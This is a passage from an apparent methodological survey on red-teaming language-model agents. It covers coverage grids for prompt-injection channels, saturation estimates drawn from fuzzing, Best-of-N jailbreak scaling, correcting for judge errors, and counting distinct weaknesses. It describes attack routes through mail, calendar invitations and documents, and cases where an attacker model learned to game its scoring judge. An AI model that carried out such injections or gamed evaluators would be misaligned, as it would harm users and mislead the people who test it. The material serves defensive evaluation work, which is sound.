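*RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether a model keeps to an assigned role, such as a tutor who must not hand over complete solutions. Its grid has 64 cells, each combining one of four kinds of request, one of four ways of handling the conversation and one of four rules of the role. A cell counts as covered once a simulated user has made that kind of request and handled the conversation in that way while targeting that rule. The model doesn't have to break the rule, so coverage still measures how much of the grid was tried even if the model never fails.

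Each of the 15 campaigns had 240 conversations and covered at least 89% of the grid, and 12 covered more than 98%. When Ghate and colleagues asked a language model to invent difficult users without the grid, coverage fell to between 39% and 69%.

With the grid, the same number of conversations also revealed 26% more types of failure. Ghate and colleagues identified the types by grouping failures with similar embeddings, without using the grid's cells, so the result isn't circular. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that wider coverage exposes more ways to fail. It doesn't show that a model with no failures across a fully covered grid would be safe.

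The simulated users behave like ordinary people with awkward requests, and none tries to attack the model. The grid includes a student with an assignment due in an hour, but no stranger who hides an instruction in an email. Ghate and colleagues also note that the grid has no dimension for emotion or for how pressure builds.

### Tools and data channels

An agent's tools and sources of data are easier to count, because the developer already has a list of them. Suppose the office agent reads mail, attachments, calendar invitations, web pages and shared documents. It also has four tools for making changes, which let it send mail, add calendar entries, delete files and share files. A prompt injection can come from any of the five sources and target any of the four tools, which gives 20 combinations.

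If a harness puts every injection in an email and the goal is always to create a calendar entry, it covers only one of the 20 combinations of location and goal, however well the injections are worded. This can easily happen with a public benchmark. AutoPI's 132 sub-techniques vary only the text, while the benchmark fixes where the text appears and what the attacker wants. *ASPIRE* reports the tools and environments involved, but only for successful attacks.

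To count attempts accurately, a developer has to check the logs. A channel counts as exercised only if the agent read the planted text, since an injection in a document the agent never opened tests nothing. For a guardrail on tool calls, a tool counts as exercised only if the guardrail had to judge a forbidden call to it. If the model ignores every injection, the guardrail is like line 3 in the restaurant program, because it receives only harmless calls. The developer can fix that by writing forbidden calls by hand and sending them straight to the guardrail.

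This measure ignores the wording of the attacks, so it can't show whether they were any good. None of these studies tests whether it predicts breaks. The case for it is the same as for line coverage in software testing. A harness that never plants anything in a calendar invitation can't find a weakness there.

### A full grid with the weakness outside it

A developer might draw a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles. If the harness makes 20 attempts in each of the 100 cells and all 2,000 fail, coverage is 100% and the ASR is 0%. If the attempts are independent, the upper bound on the success rate is 3/2,000, or 0.15%.

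Now suppose there is an eleventh style, which the developer hadn't thought of, and it works 60% of the time in every risk category. The 0.15% bound doesn't apply to this style, because it holds only for attacks drawn in the same way as the 2,000. Making 200,000 attempts inside the grid would lower the bound to 0.0015%, but the eleventh style would still work 60% of the time. If someone later added that style to the grid, the old test's coverage would drop from 100% to 91%, which would still look reassuringly high.

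Damianakis and Psounis express the general point as an inequality. Let *R*(*c*) be the share of scenarios in which the target withstands the best attacker restricted to class *c*. The target's robustness is the minimum of *R*(*c*) over all classes. A test that leaves out some classes takes the minimum over fewer values, so its result can only be equal to or higher than the true robustness. In the example, the developer measures 100% over ten styles, while the true figure over eleven is at most 40%.

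A covered cell isn't necessarily safe. If one in 50 ways of writing an attack in a cell would work, 20 independent attempts have about a 67% chance (0.98^20) of all failing. A weak attacker model makes this worse, because it can make 20 clumsy attempts in every cell and reach 100% coverage with almost no chance of finding an attack that works.

Attackers can also combine techniques. Damianakis and Psounis cite a finding that the median hand-written injection template uses three, but their own harness asks for only one sub-technique at a time. PIAtlas has 34 single techniques, which can form 5,984 different sets of three. Testing each technique alone leaves these combinations untried, just as a tester can run every line of a program without running every path through it.

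### Coverage claims a developer can defend

Nobody has a list of all possible attacks, so a claim such as "we covered 95% of the attack space" is not defensible. A claim about a finite list that other people can check is much better. For the office agent, the developer could report that the agent read planted text from all five channels, that attacks through each channel targeted all four tools, and that the guardrail judged at least one forbidden call to each tool. The list comes from the agent's configuration, so an outsider can verify it. The claim no longer holds once the developer adds a tool.

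A developer can also report coverage of a published taxonomy, as long as the report names the version, the attacker model and the number of attempts per technique. Someone should read a sample of the attempts, since an attacker model doesn't always write the kind of attack it was prompted to write. The report should list attempts and successes in separate columns, so that readers can see, for example, that the harness tried each of the 34 techniques at least 20 times and that three worked. A single figure such as "9% technique coverage" could describe either a robust agent or a test that tried few techniques.

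Böhme and colleagues recommend reporting both coverage and bugs found for fuzzers, and it makes sense to report both coverage and ASR for red teaming. The gaps are the most reliable part of a coverage report. A covered cell may still contain a weakness, but if the harness never tried a calendar invitation, the developer knows that the test provides no direct evidence about invitations, and knows what to test next.

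## Saturation: what it means when attacks stop finding anything new

Most tests find a lot at first and then less and less. A harness might find six ways past a guardrail on its first day, one on the second and none for the rest of the week. It has then reached saturation, meaning that more testing by the same method finds almost nothing new. This can happen because the guardrail has no weaknesses left or because the harness can't find the ones that remain.

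### Testing as a search for species

Ecologists who count insects in a rainforest always miss some rare species, and they have statistical methods for estimating how many they missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies these methods to fuzzing. It treats each generated input as a captured insect and the kind of behaviour the input causes, such as its path through the program's code, as the insect's species. For the office agent, the species could be sequences of tool calls, with successful attacks counted separately from failed ones.

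Most of the information about undiscovered kinds comes from the rare ones. If many kinds have turned up only once, there are probably others that haven't turned up yet. If every kind has turned up dozens of times, the sample is probably nearly complete. The Good-Turing estimator, which Alan Turing developed during the Second World War while breaking Enigma codes, puts a number on this:

P(next input shows a new kind) ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

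Here *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and *n* is the number of inputs. To see why this works, imagine shuffling the *n* inputs into a random order. The last one shows a new kind only if no other input shows that kind, and the chance of that is *f*₁ / *n*. The next input should have about the same chance of showing a new kind.

Suppose a harness runs 1,000 attacks against the office agent, and five sequences of tool calls occur exactly once. The chance that the next attack produces a new sequence is about 5/1,000, or 0.5%, so the harness would need about 200 more attacks on average to produce one.

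If none of the 1,000 attacks was a break, any break would count as a new kind, so 0.5% is also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next attack will be a break. But many new kinds would be harmless, such as the agent checking the calendar before the mail. The zero-success bound for 1,000 independent failed attacks is lower, at 0.3%, and doesn't require sorting attacks into kinds. Good-Turing is therefore more useful for deciding whether to keep testing than for judging how safe the agent is.

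Böhme illustrates the method with a run of the fuzzer AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads image files. AFL found no crashes.

| Running time | Inputs | Paths seen once | Paths seen twice | Inputs needed for the next new path | Estimated share of paths found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 70 | 142,000 | 77.6% |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 42 | 1.3 million | 97.9% |

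The time since the last discovery would have been a poor guide to how rare new paths had become. After 12 hours, AFL had last found a new path 18 minutes earlier, but after 24 hours it had found one just 31 seconds earlier, even though new paths were by then about nine times rarer.

The last column uses another estimator from ecology, which puts the total number of kinds at *S* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂), where *S* is the number found so far and *f*₂ is the number seen exactly twice. After 24 hours, the estimate was about 5,200 paths. AFL had found 5,392 by the end of the week, so this was slightly too low.

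These estimates cover only what the same fuzzer could find from the same seeds. Böhme compares this limit to that of a light trap, which may miss insects that light doesn't attract. Leaving the trap out for more nights won't help much. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) likewise points out that a fuzzer can't find bugs in code outside its search space.

According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), Good-Turing can estimate the chance that an attacker finds a vulnerability the tester missed only if the attacker has similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer that is no more efficient. A developer who tests with a weak attacker model therefore gets no estimate for stronger attackers.

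### Where a harness violates the assumptions

Good-Turing assumes that inputs are independent and come from a distribution that doesn't change during the test, though that distribution can favour some kinds of input over others. An attack harness that learns from its failures violates both assumptions.

Many fuzzers learn too, which can make them seem saturated when they aren't. In the libjpeg-turbo run, the number of paths appeared to level off at about 3,000 just before the six-hour mark, and then AFL suddenly found many more. Such a jump can happen when a fuzzer generates the right "magic number", a fixed value that a program checks before it processes the rest of a file.

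Simple stopping rules can fail for the same reason. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, by Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, gives the example of stopping once a fuzzer finds fewer than 10 new branches in 15 minutes. The fuzzer AFL has its own rule, which ends a long run after a full pass through its queue without a new path. On the encryption library OpenSSL, this rule would have stopped AFL by six hours, when it had found 1,041 paths on average. By 100 hours, it had found 1,444.

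Böhme and Liyanage (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that this problem, called adaptive bias, could still be severe when discoveries slowed, although Böhme had expected it to fade. The chance of finding a particular error rises as the fuzzer learns, so estimators designed for fuzzers that don't learn greatly underestimate the remaining risk. An engineer who relies on them might have to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach the level of risk she thinks she has already reached.

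Correcting for adaptive bias is difficult. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) used eight programs to test three estimators meant for fuzzers that learn. On average, one estimated the chance of a new discovery at about 1/2,600 of the true value, while the other two gave about 70 and 33 times the true value. A red team that makes a few thousand attacks has far less data than a fuzzer.

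There may be a point in each run after which the bias is small enough to ignore. One proposal is to wait until the number of kinds seen once has fallen to the number seen twice. The libjpeg-turbo run had not reached that point after 24 hours, when it still had 95 paths seen once and 42 seen twice. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test the proposal.

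New behaviours also tend to appear together. Suppose the developer counts individual actions instead of whole sequences, and one of 1,000 attacks sends the agent into a shared folder, where it takes five actions seen in no other attack. Good-Turing counts all five and gives 0.5%, although only that attack found anything new. Lee and Böhme count the inputs that show at least one behaviour seen only once, which gives 0.1%. On fuzzers that don't learn, this reduced the median error to about a fifth.

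The estimate also depends on how the developer groups the results:

| How the developer groups 1,000 attacks | Kinds seen once | Estimated chance of something new |
|---|---|---|
| By exact wording, with no two attacks identical | 1,000 | 100% |
| By sequence of tool calls | 5 | 0.5% |
| By whether the guardrail blocked the attack, with many results of each type | 0 | 0% |

All three estimates could come from the same log, so a developer who chooses the grouping after seeing the results can make the test look as complete as they like. It is better to choose the grouping beforehand and report it with the estimate.

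The attacker model's instructions can also distort the count. If the model is instructed never to repeat itself, almost every attack may look new. For this reason, Böhme excludes fuzzers designed to do something new with every input. But if the harness keeps rewording one template, new kinds of attack soon stop appearing, even though no other template has been tried.

### The exponential cost of new discoveries

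Developers would find a week without discoveries less surprising if they expected each discovery to take much longer than the last. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how discovery slows by running two fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the same bugs. But finding more bugs in the same time required exponentially more machines, so each extra bug might need twice as many machines as the one before.

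The study simulated thousands of machines by dividing the times in recorded runs, treating a discovery after 60 minutes on one machine as a discovery after 30 minutes on two. This ignores the work of coordinating the machines, so finding new bugs would take more resources than estimated.

Suppose a program has one bug that a fuzzer triggers once in 100 inputs, another once in 200, another once in 400, and so on. The fuzzer will tend to find the first after about 100 inputs, the second after about 200, and about one more each time the total number of inputs doubles. After 800 inputs, it may find nothing new for hundreds more, even though it will tend to find another bug by about 1,600.

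Heavy testing gives a developer some protection if they fix everything it finds, because an attacker with the same fuzzer then needs far more computing power to find anything else. That protection disappears if the attacker has a different method. It also disappears once someone publishes a working attack, because finding a known weakness again takes little computing power.

### Success rates after many attempts

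The ASR follows a similar pattern. Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tested an attack that makes random changes to a refused prompt and tries again. The ASR roughly followed a power law,

−log(ASR) = *aN*^(−*b*)

where *N* is the number of attempts per prompt, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. The formula let them forecast the ASR from a tenth as many attempts.

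This growth is surprisingly slow. If every prompt had a 10% chance of success on each attempt, the ASR would reach 65% after 10 attempts and almost 100% after 100. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) examines why a power law appears instead. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) cites it among several papers that explain the power law as the result of averaging over prompts of very different difficulty.

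The table shows the effect for four equally large groups of prompts, which differ in their chance of success on each attempt.

| Attempts per prompt | 10% group | 1% group | 0.1% group | 0.01% group | Overall ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 91% |

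Within each group, success comes quickly once there are enough attempts. Overall, each tenfold increase from 10 attempts onwards adds about 24 percentage points to the attack success rate (ASR), much as each doubling of machines adds about one bug in the fuzzing example. Going from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 would raise the ASR by 23 points, but a developer who stops at 1,000 and tries another 100 to check will see it rise by only about one point and could mistake this for saturation.

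Biroli disputes that the growth follows an exact power law, because the exponent drifts as attempts increase. Hughes and colleagues saw a hint of this in GPT-4o, whose ASR seemed to grow slightly faster than the law predicts. Other researchers had reported that growth eventually becomes exponential, which Biroli attributes to the limited number of prompts in their tests. In the table, only the hardest group still resists after 10,000 attempts, so the overall curve follows that group from then on.

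Biroli's alternative model has five parameters. Fitted to at most 100 variations per prompt, it predicted the attack success rate for up to 10,000 variations on open models with three to nine billion parameters. But Biroli excludes attacks such as PAIR, which revise each prompt based on the reply, so a curve fitted to random variations can't show how often an attacker model that learns from its failures would succeed.

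### Forecasting failures that haven't happened yet

A test that finds no failures can still help predict rare ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the probability that each query produces a particular harmful output, even if that output never appears during the test. A query with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a failure is more worrying than one with a one-in-a-billion chance, although both would probably produce no failures in ten attempts. The method uses the highest probabilities in a small sample of queries to predict how often even higher ones will occur in use.

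Such forecasts depend heavily on the curve fitted to the extreme values. In these experiments, the commonly used log-normal distribution underestimated the extremes only moderately, but its predictions of how often the behaviour would occur were far too low. Biroli's model also uses a log-normal distribution and forecast well in its own tests, so a curve that works for one kind of attack may fail for another.

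*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the chance that at least one of many future queries will be dangerous, using the same calculation as for repeated attempts. If one query in 10,000 exceeds some level of risk, the chance that at least one of 20,000 queries does is about 86%.

This assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. That may be reasonable for ordinary users, but attackers look for dangerous queries. The 20,000 queries in the example could come from one attacker sending variants of a prompt that has already worked.

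### One harness, one target

In one case, we know that a harness levelled off while weaknesses remained. Nasr and colleagues gave their evolutionary search up to 800 queries per scenario, but it mostly stopped improving after 100 to 200. The search succeeded in 20 (69%) of the 29 scenarios that people also attacked. People collectively broke all 29, including the nine where the search failed.

Suppose a developer had tested one of those nine scenarios with the search, and the last 600 queries had all failed. The zero-success bound of 0.5% would at best describe this search after it had stopped producing new kinds of attack, and would not indicate what a person could do.

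The level at which a search stops improving depends on the target as well as the harness. The same search succeeded in 100% of scenarios against an undefended agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 75% against one running on GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues believe that just running several searches in parallel could also achieve a high attack success rate against GPT-5 Mini.

An attacker can also start improving again after a long period without progress. In another experiment, Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against Data Sentinel, a guardrail that asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and raises an alarm if the text distracts the model. Early attacks all scored poorly. Midway through training, the attacker found a few that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that exploited details of the guardrail. A developer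 who had stopped testing before then would have concluded that Data Sentinel was robust.

### Checking whether the method has run out

When a harness stops finding anything new, a developer can change part of it and see whether discoveries resume. It is best to change one part at a time and keep the target the same, so that the developer knows which change made the difference.

Restarting the harness is the easiest check. A search can get stuck because of a few early choices, and a fresh run may go in another direction. Nasr and colleagues ran their search only once per scenario, and its results varied a lot between runs. They expect restarts to help but did not test this. Since the search mostly levelled off within 200 queries, a developer could split the 800 queries into four runs of 200.

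The overlap between two runs helps estimate how many kinds of behaviour the method has yet to find. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals in one catch, then counting how many in a second catch have marks. Similarly, if one run finds 12 kinds of behaviour, another finds 10, and they have four in common, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 4 = 30. The two runs have found only 18 of these. If they had nine in common, the estimate would be about 13, and they would have found nearly all of them. Both runs tend to find the easier kinds, so the true total is usually higher than the estimate.

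If restarts keep finding the same things, a red team can change the seeds. Lee and Böhme suggest that once the remaining risk appears low, resources should move to a run with different seeds or to another technique. Böhme and Falk removed the projects' own seed files from their experiments because the fuzzer stopped finding new behaviour almost immediately with many of them. A red team could drop its templates or switch to an unrelated family of attacks.

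Restarts and new seeds leave the attacker model unchanged, so they can't reveal attacks that it is unable to write. To check for those, the developer can run a stronger attacker model on the goals that the first one failed to achieve. A small sample can be enough. If the stronger model can achieve 20% of those goals, testing it on 15 chosen at random gives a 96% chance of at least one success. Even one valid success shows that the target still had weaknesses that the first attacker couldn't find.

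If the stronger model fails on all 15 goals, it probably can't achieve many of them with that harness and budget. Giving it the first attacker's logs makes the test harder for the guardrail, because the model can then start from the attacks that came closest to working.

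## The judge and the count: what is a break, and how many are there

A reported success by a stronger attacker model is meaningful only if the attack really worked. The judge decides whether it did, so the judge's errors affect the attack success rate (ASR). A developer also can't infer the number of weaknesses from the number of real breaks, because 50 breaks may all exploit the same weakness.

### Crashes, environment checks and LLM judges

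A fuzzer's usual oracle, a crash, raises few false alarms but misses many bugs. A program that reads past the end of a block of memory crashes only if it isn't allowed to read the memory beyond. Otherwise it keeps running with bad data. Fuzzing researchers therefore often build the program with a memory-error detector such as AddressSanitizer, which adds checks that report many of these errors even when the program wouldn't otherwise crash.

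The test setup can also cause a crash. Schloegel and colleagues re-ran MemLock, a fuzzer that looks for inputs that exhaust a program's memory. For one program, MemLock's developers had lowered the limit on the stack, a region of working memory. Schloegel and colleagues could reproduce the claimed crashes only with the lowered limit.

The closest thing to a crash in an agent test is an environment check, such as a rule that looks for the duck reminder in the calendar. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that four of five prompt injection benchmarks mainly use checks like this, which match text in the agent's environment or its function calls.

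Such a check can be too strict. *Render Before Reading* (2026) points out that if an attacker asks for a bank transfer and the agent sends the money to the wrong account, AgentDojo records a failed attack. But the agent still obeyed the attacker, and it may get the account right next time. The paper therefore adds a relaxed measure that also counts attempts with incorrect or incomplete details.

An agent can also pass a check for reasons unrelated to security. In the same paper, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of zero under its default instructions, but the logs showed that it often put off financial actions because the request lacked details. The researchers then instructed it to act without asking for clarification, so that they would not count hesitation as resistance.

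Other checks are too loose. Agent Security Bench, another set of simulated tasks, counts an attack as successful if the agent calls one of the attacker's tools. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) found in *Indirect Prompt Injections* that the benchmark added those tools to the agent's selection even when the agent had not chosen them. When they let an undefended GPT-4o agent choose freely from all the tools, including the attacker's, the ASR fell from 73.58% to 9.25%. Most of the reported failures had therefore come from the test setup, as with MemLock's lowered limit.

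Jailbreak studies usually use an LLM judge, which can mistake a harmless reply for a break because it sounds cooperative. It can also miss harmful content that comes with disclaimers or in an unfamiliar style. These errors are harder to find than a bug in an environment check, because the judge's decisions don't come from a rule in the code that someone can read.

### What judge errors do to the ASR

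Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real breaks the judge counts as breaks. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks the judge counts as breaks.

Let *α* be the true success rate. Real breaks make up a share *α* of the attempts, and the judge counts a fraction TPR of them. Failed attacks make up the remaining 1 − *α*, and the judge wrongly counts a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two gives the formula in Chouldechova and colleagues:

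expected ASR = TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*)

The right-hand side equals FPR + (TPR − FPR) × *α*, so a developer who knows both error rates can solve for the true rate:

*α* = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. It is a standard way to estimate, using an imperfect test, how common a condition is.

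Suppose a harness makes one attempt at each of 1,000 goals and the judge reports 60 breaks, an ASR of 6%. If the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05, the estimated true rate is (0.06 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05), or about 1.2%. That is about 12 real breaks, of which the judge caught 11. The other 49 reported breaks were failed attacks. The judge is right about 95% of the time, but more than four-fifths of the breaks it reports are false because failed attacks far outnumber real breaks.

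*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the judge's error rates from a calibration set, a sample that people have labelled by hand. When the attack success rate is low, estimating the FPR precisely enough requires a large sample. If the judge wrongly flags 10 of 200 attacks that people labelled as failed, the FPR is probably between 2.4% and 9%. The true success rate in the example could be anything from zero to about 4%.

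At the upper end of that range the formula gives a negative number, because the expected false alarms outnumber the breaks the judge reported. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of machine-written peer reviews that uses the same correction, sets such estimates to zero. A zero obtained this way means that the judge's errors could account for every reported break, but it does not show that no breaks occurred. The correction also becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes, because it then divides by a number near zero.

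With so few reported breaks, it is often easier for a person to read all 60. That would remove the 49 false alarms, and reading a sample of the other 940 replies would give some idea of how many breaks the judge missed.

Judge errors also distort comparisons. If a guardrail cuts the true success rate from 20% to 2%, the judge in the example would report 22% and 6.7%. A tenfold improvement would look like a threefold one, because false alarms don't fall along with real breaks.

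That assumes the judge makes the same errors on both targets. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which it doesn't. Two systems are equally safe, with a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet one system scores 46% and the other 60%. Those figures imply the following error rates:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
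| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

The judge misses more breaks on system A and raises more false alarms on system B. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference, so a developer needs both error rates for each target. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which two kinds of judge often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe replies for harmful ones, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

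A guardrail can cause this problem by itself, because it often replaces a reply with a standard refusal, which is very easy to judge. Suppose a guardrail blocks only rambling, harmless replies that confuse the judge, which lowers the FPR from 5% to 1%. If the true rate stays at 2%, the ASR falls from 6.7% to 2.8%, even though the guardrail stopped no real breaks.

### Changing only the judge

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) measured how much results depend on the judge by changing only the judge. They used Garak, a popular open-source program that runs collections of known attacks on a model. They ran 25 categories of attack on three models, three times each, and saved about 23,000 pairs of prompts and replies. They first scored the replies with Garak's own judges, most of which are simple rules, such as a search for typical refusal phrases. Then they had a language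 model, Grok-4.1, judge the same replies.

The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half the replies in six. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% in a category called Continuation to 97% in one called Misleading.

Disagreement alone doesn't show which judge was wrong, so another model, GPT-5.2, labeled the replies in the 22 unstable categories without seeing the earlier verdicts. Garak's judges matched its labels 72% of the time, and Grok matched them 89% of the time. On attacks that ask for malware, Garak's judges matched only 20.7% of the labels. But they matched more labels than Grok did in four categories, and switching all the judges to Grok gave slightly lower accuracy than switching 17 of them.

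For some categories, Erez and colleagues put the resulting uncertainty in the ASR at up to 33 percentage points in either direction. This is close to a worst case, because they base the range on how often Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed, and disagreements in opposite directions partly cancel out. Still, a developer who got an ASR of 20% from one scan and 45% from another couldn't assume the model had changed.

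GPT-5.2 is also a language model, so it may share some of Grok's mistakes. On 200 replies that one researcher labelled by hand, it matched his labels 93% of the time, with ten false alarms and four misses. No judge matched more than 62.5% of the labels in a category about controversial topics. Better judges may not help there, because the category may lack a clear definition of success.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used far more human labels and reached a bleaker result. It collected 6,642 labels on replies from four open models under five kinds of attack and used them to test four widely used safety judges. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. HarmBench's judge was right on 45% of one model's replies to plain harmful requests and 58% of another's.

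The sample was unusually hard, though, because people saved effort by labelling only replies that an earlier judge had flagged as harmful. Most attacks end in a plain refusal, which almost any judge gets right, so accuracy over all replies would be much higher. But the ASR counts the flagged replies as successes, and a second judge that can't tell which of them are actually harmful is little use for checking the first.

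Adding more judges doesn't reliably help either. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were nearly unanimous on several kinds of harmful request and still disagreed with the human labels. In the Garak experiment, a majority vote of three models was slightly less accurate than Grok alone.

False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts, because a goal usually counts as met if the judge flags any one attempt. If the FPR is 5% and the errors are independent, a target that never breaks will have an ASR of 72% after 25 attempts per goal (1 − 0.95^25). Real errors are less independent, because a judge that classifies one refusal correctly will usually classify a similar one correctly too, but the effect can still be large. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N, which keeps randomly changing a refused prompt, had the highest ASR of any attack. It had the lowest after the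 researchers multiplied each ASR by the share of flagged replies that people confirmed as harmful.

The paper's remedy is to keep attacking after the first flagged reply and collect several flagged replies for each goal. This makes it more likely that at least one is a real break, but someone still has to check which ones are.

### Attackers that exploit the score

The judge errors described so far are accidental. An attacker that learns from the judge's score can also learn to cause them, which researchers call reward hacking. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a search for high scores will tend to find ways to fool the judge if that is easier than breaking the target.

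Nasr and colleagues saw this happen with StruQ, a defence that trains a model to ignore instructions hidden in data. An attack on StruQ succeeds if it makes the model output a chosen phrase instead of doing its task, and the score depended on how likely the model was to produce that phrase. In one version of the test, the attacker could choose both the phrase and the surrounding text. It soon learned to repeat a string many times. This scored highly because language models tend to continue a repeated pattern, so the result was almost useless for judging StruQ.

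They checked all their attacks by hand to make sure that none exploited the scoring. Even AgentDojo's automatic environment check sometimes failed during their competition for human attackers, so people ruled on the entries that competitors appealed. Appeals correct only successes that were wrongly marked as failures, since a competitor has no reason to appeal an undeserved success.

A safer arrangement uses one judge to guide the attacker and a different one to grade the results. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) used this arrangement in an updated version of the capability-gap study. The attacker model also served as the judge inside the attack loop, while HarmBench's judge graded every reply afterwards and had no influence on the attack.

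This separation let them test how much the inner judge matters. They ran PAIR with two attacker models, Vicuna-7b and Llama3-8b, and changed only the inner judge. More capable judges raised ASR@1, the success rate of the single prompt that the inner judge ranked highest. They made almost no difference to ASR@25, which counts a goal as met if any of the 25 prompts worked. So a better judge picked out the best prompt more often but did not lead the attacker to write better prompts.

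One likely reason is that the attacker in PAIR also receives the target's replies, which contain more information than a score. The result may not hold for attackers trained by reinforcement learning, because the score determines what they learn. For PAIR, at least, a developer can spend less on the inner judge and more on grading the results. That grading has to be accurate, because ASR@25 gives the final judge 25 chances per goal to produce a false positive.

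The final judge should also differ from the guardrail. Suppose a developer uses Llama Guard both to block harmful replies and to judge the test. Llama Guard has already classified every reply it lets through as harmless, so if the judge sees the same text and uses the same settings, the ASR will be close to zero no matter how many harmful replies get through.

### Fifty-seven thousand crashes and nine fixes

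Even after the developer has removed every false alarm, breaks can far outnumber the weaknesses that cause them. Fuzzing researchers have found the same with crashes and bugs.

A fuzzer may trigger the same bug thousands of times, so AFL tries to count only "unique" crashes. It treats a crash as new if the program took a branch not seen in any earlier crash, or skipped one seen in all of them. If two routes through a program lead to the same faulty line, AFL counts two unique crashes.

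Klees and colleagues measured how far this inflates the count on cxxfilt, one of the programs from their seed experiments. AFL and AFLFast had produced 57,142 supposedly unique crashing inputs. The developers had since fixed most of the underlying bugs, so the researchers built 812 later versions of the program and ran every input on each. If an input stopped crashing the program after a change, that change had fixed its bug. Nine fixes accounted for all but about a hundred of the inputs.

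The inflated count also changed the comparison between the fuzzers. AFLFast found many more unique crashes than AFL but only slightly more bugs, and that small difference could have been due to chance. Schloegel and colleagues found that, on three programs, MemLock had significantly more unique crashes than AFL but found fewer bugs (three versus four).

Another common method groups crashes by the last few functions running when the program failed. It came much closer, with 595 groups for the nine bugs, but about 16% of the groups mixed inputs from different bugs. One bug, which only two inputs triggered, had no group of its own, so a developer who kept one input per group could have thrown away the only evidence of it.

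Even experts who report bugs one at a time overcount them. Many fuzzing papers list the CVEs they earned, which are numbered entries in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Schloegel and colleagues checked 339 of these from 35 papers:

| Status | CVEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, and fixed or acknowledged by the developers | 145 | 43% |
| Details not yet public | 88 | 26% |
| Ignored by the developers | 69 | 20% |
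| Invalid, for example a duplicate or not a bug | 37 | 11% |

Of the entries that outsiders could check, 58% held up. Six of MemLock's CVEs referred to a single bug, which the program's developers never acknowledged. Schloegel and colleagues attribute this to pressure on researchers to show that their fuzzers matter in practice. A company that sells red teaming has a similar incentive to report a long list of breaks, and usually no independent maintainer confirms them.

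A count of successful attacks on a guardrail doesn't show how many different ways people found to break it. In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, people produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, a defence that marks the text the model should trust. All of them were for the same pairing of a user's task with an injected task, though on several models. Shorter attacks also scored more, so many competitors kept trimming one that already worked.

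The ASR avoids some of this because it counts each goal once, but 40 broken goals could reflect 40 weaknesses or one.

### What is a root cause in a guardrail?

For ordinary software, Klees and colleagues define a bug by its fix, so two inputs that crash a program reveal the same bug if one suitably small code change stops both crashes. A rule-based guardrail can have bugs in this sense, such as a missing entry in a list of blocked addresses. But a guardrail that is a trained classifier has no faulty line to change. Its developers retrain it, which changes its verdicts on many texts at once and may let through some attacks that it used to block.

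The right level of explanation is also unclear. In one sense, all prompt injections have the same root cause, the missing boundary between the user's words and a third party's. But if a developer counts weaknesses by root cause, the count is one for every test, and the developer learns nothing from it. At the other extreme, each wording is a separate weakness, and the count equals the number of entries in the log.

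Suppose a harness finds 60 real breaks in the office agent. In 48 of them the agent sends mail to a stranger, and in 12 it adds a calendar entry. Some ways of grouping them give very different totals:

| How the developer groups the breaks | Number of groups |
|---|---|
| By exact wording | 60 |
| By disguise, such as a system notice or a note from a colleague | 9 |
| By channel: mail, shared documents or calendar invitations | 3 |
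| By the smallest fix that stops them | 2 |

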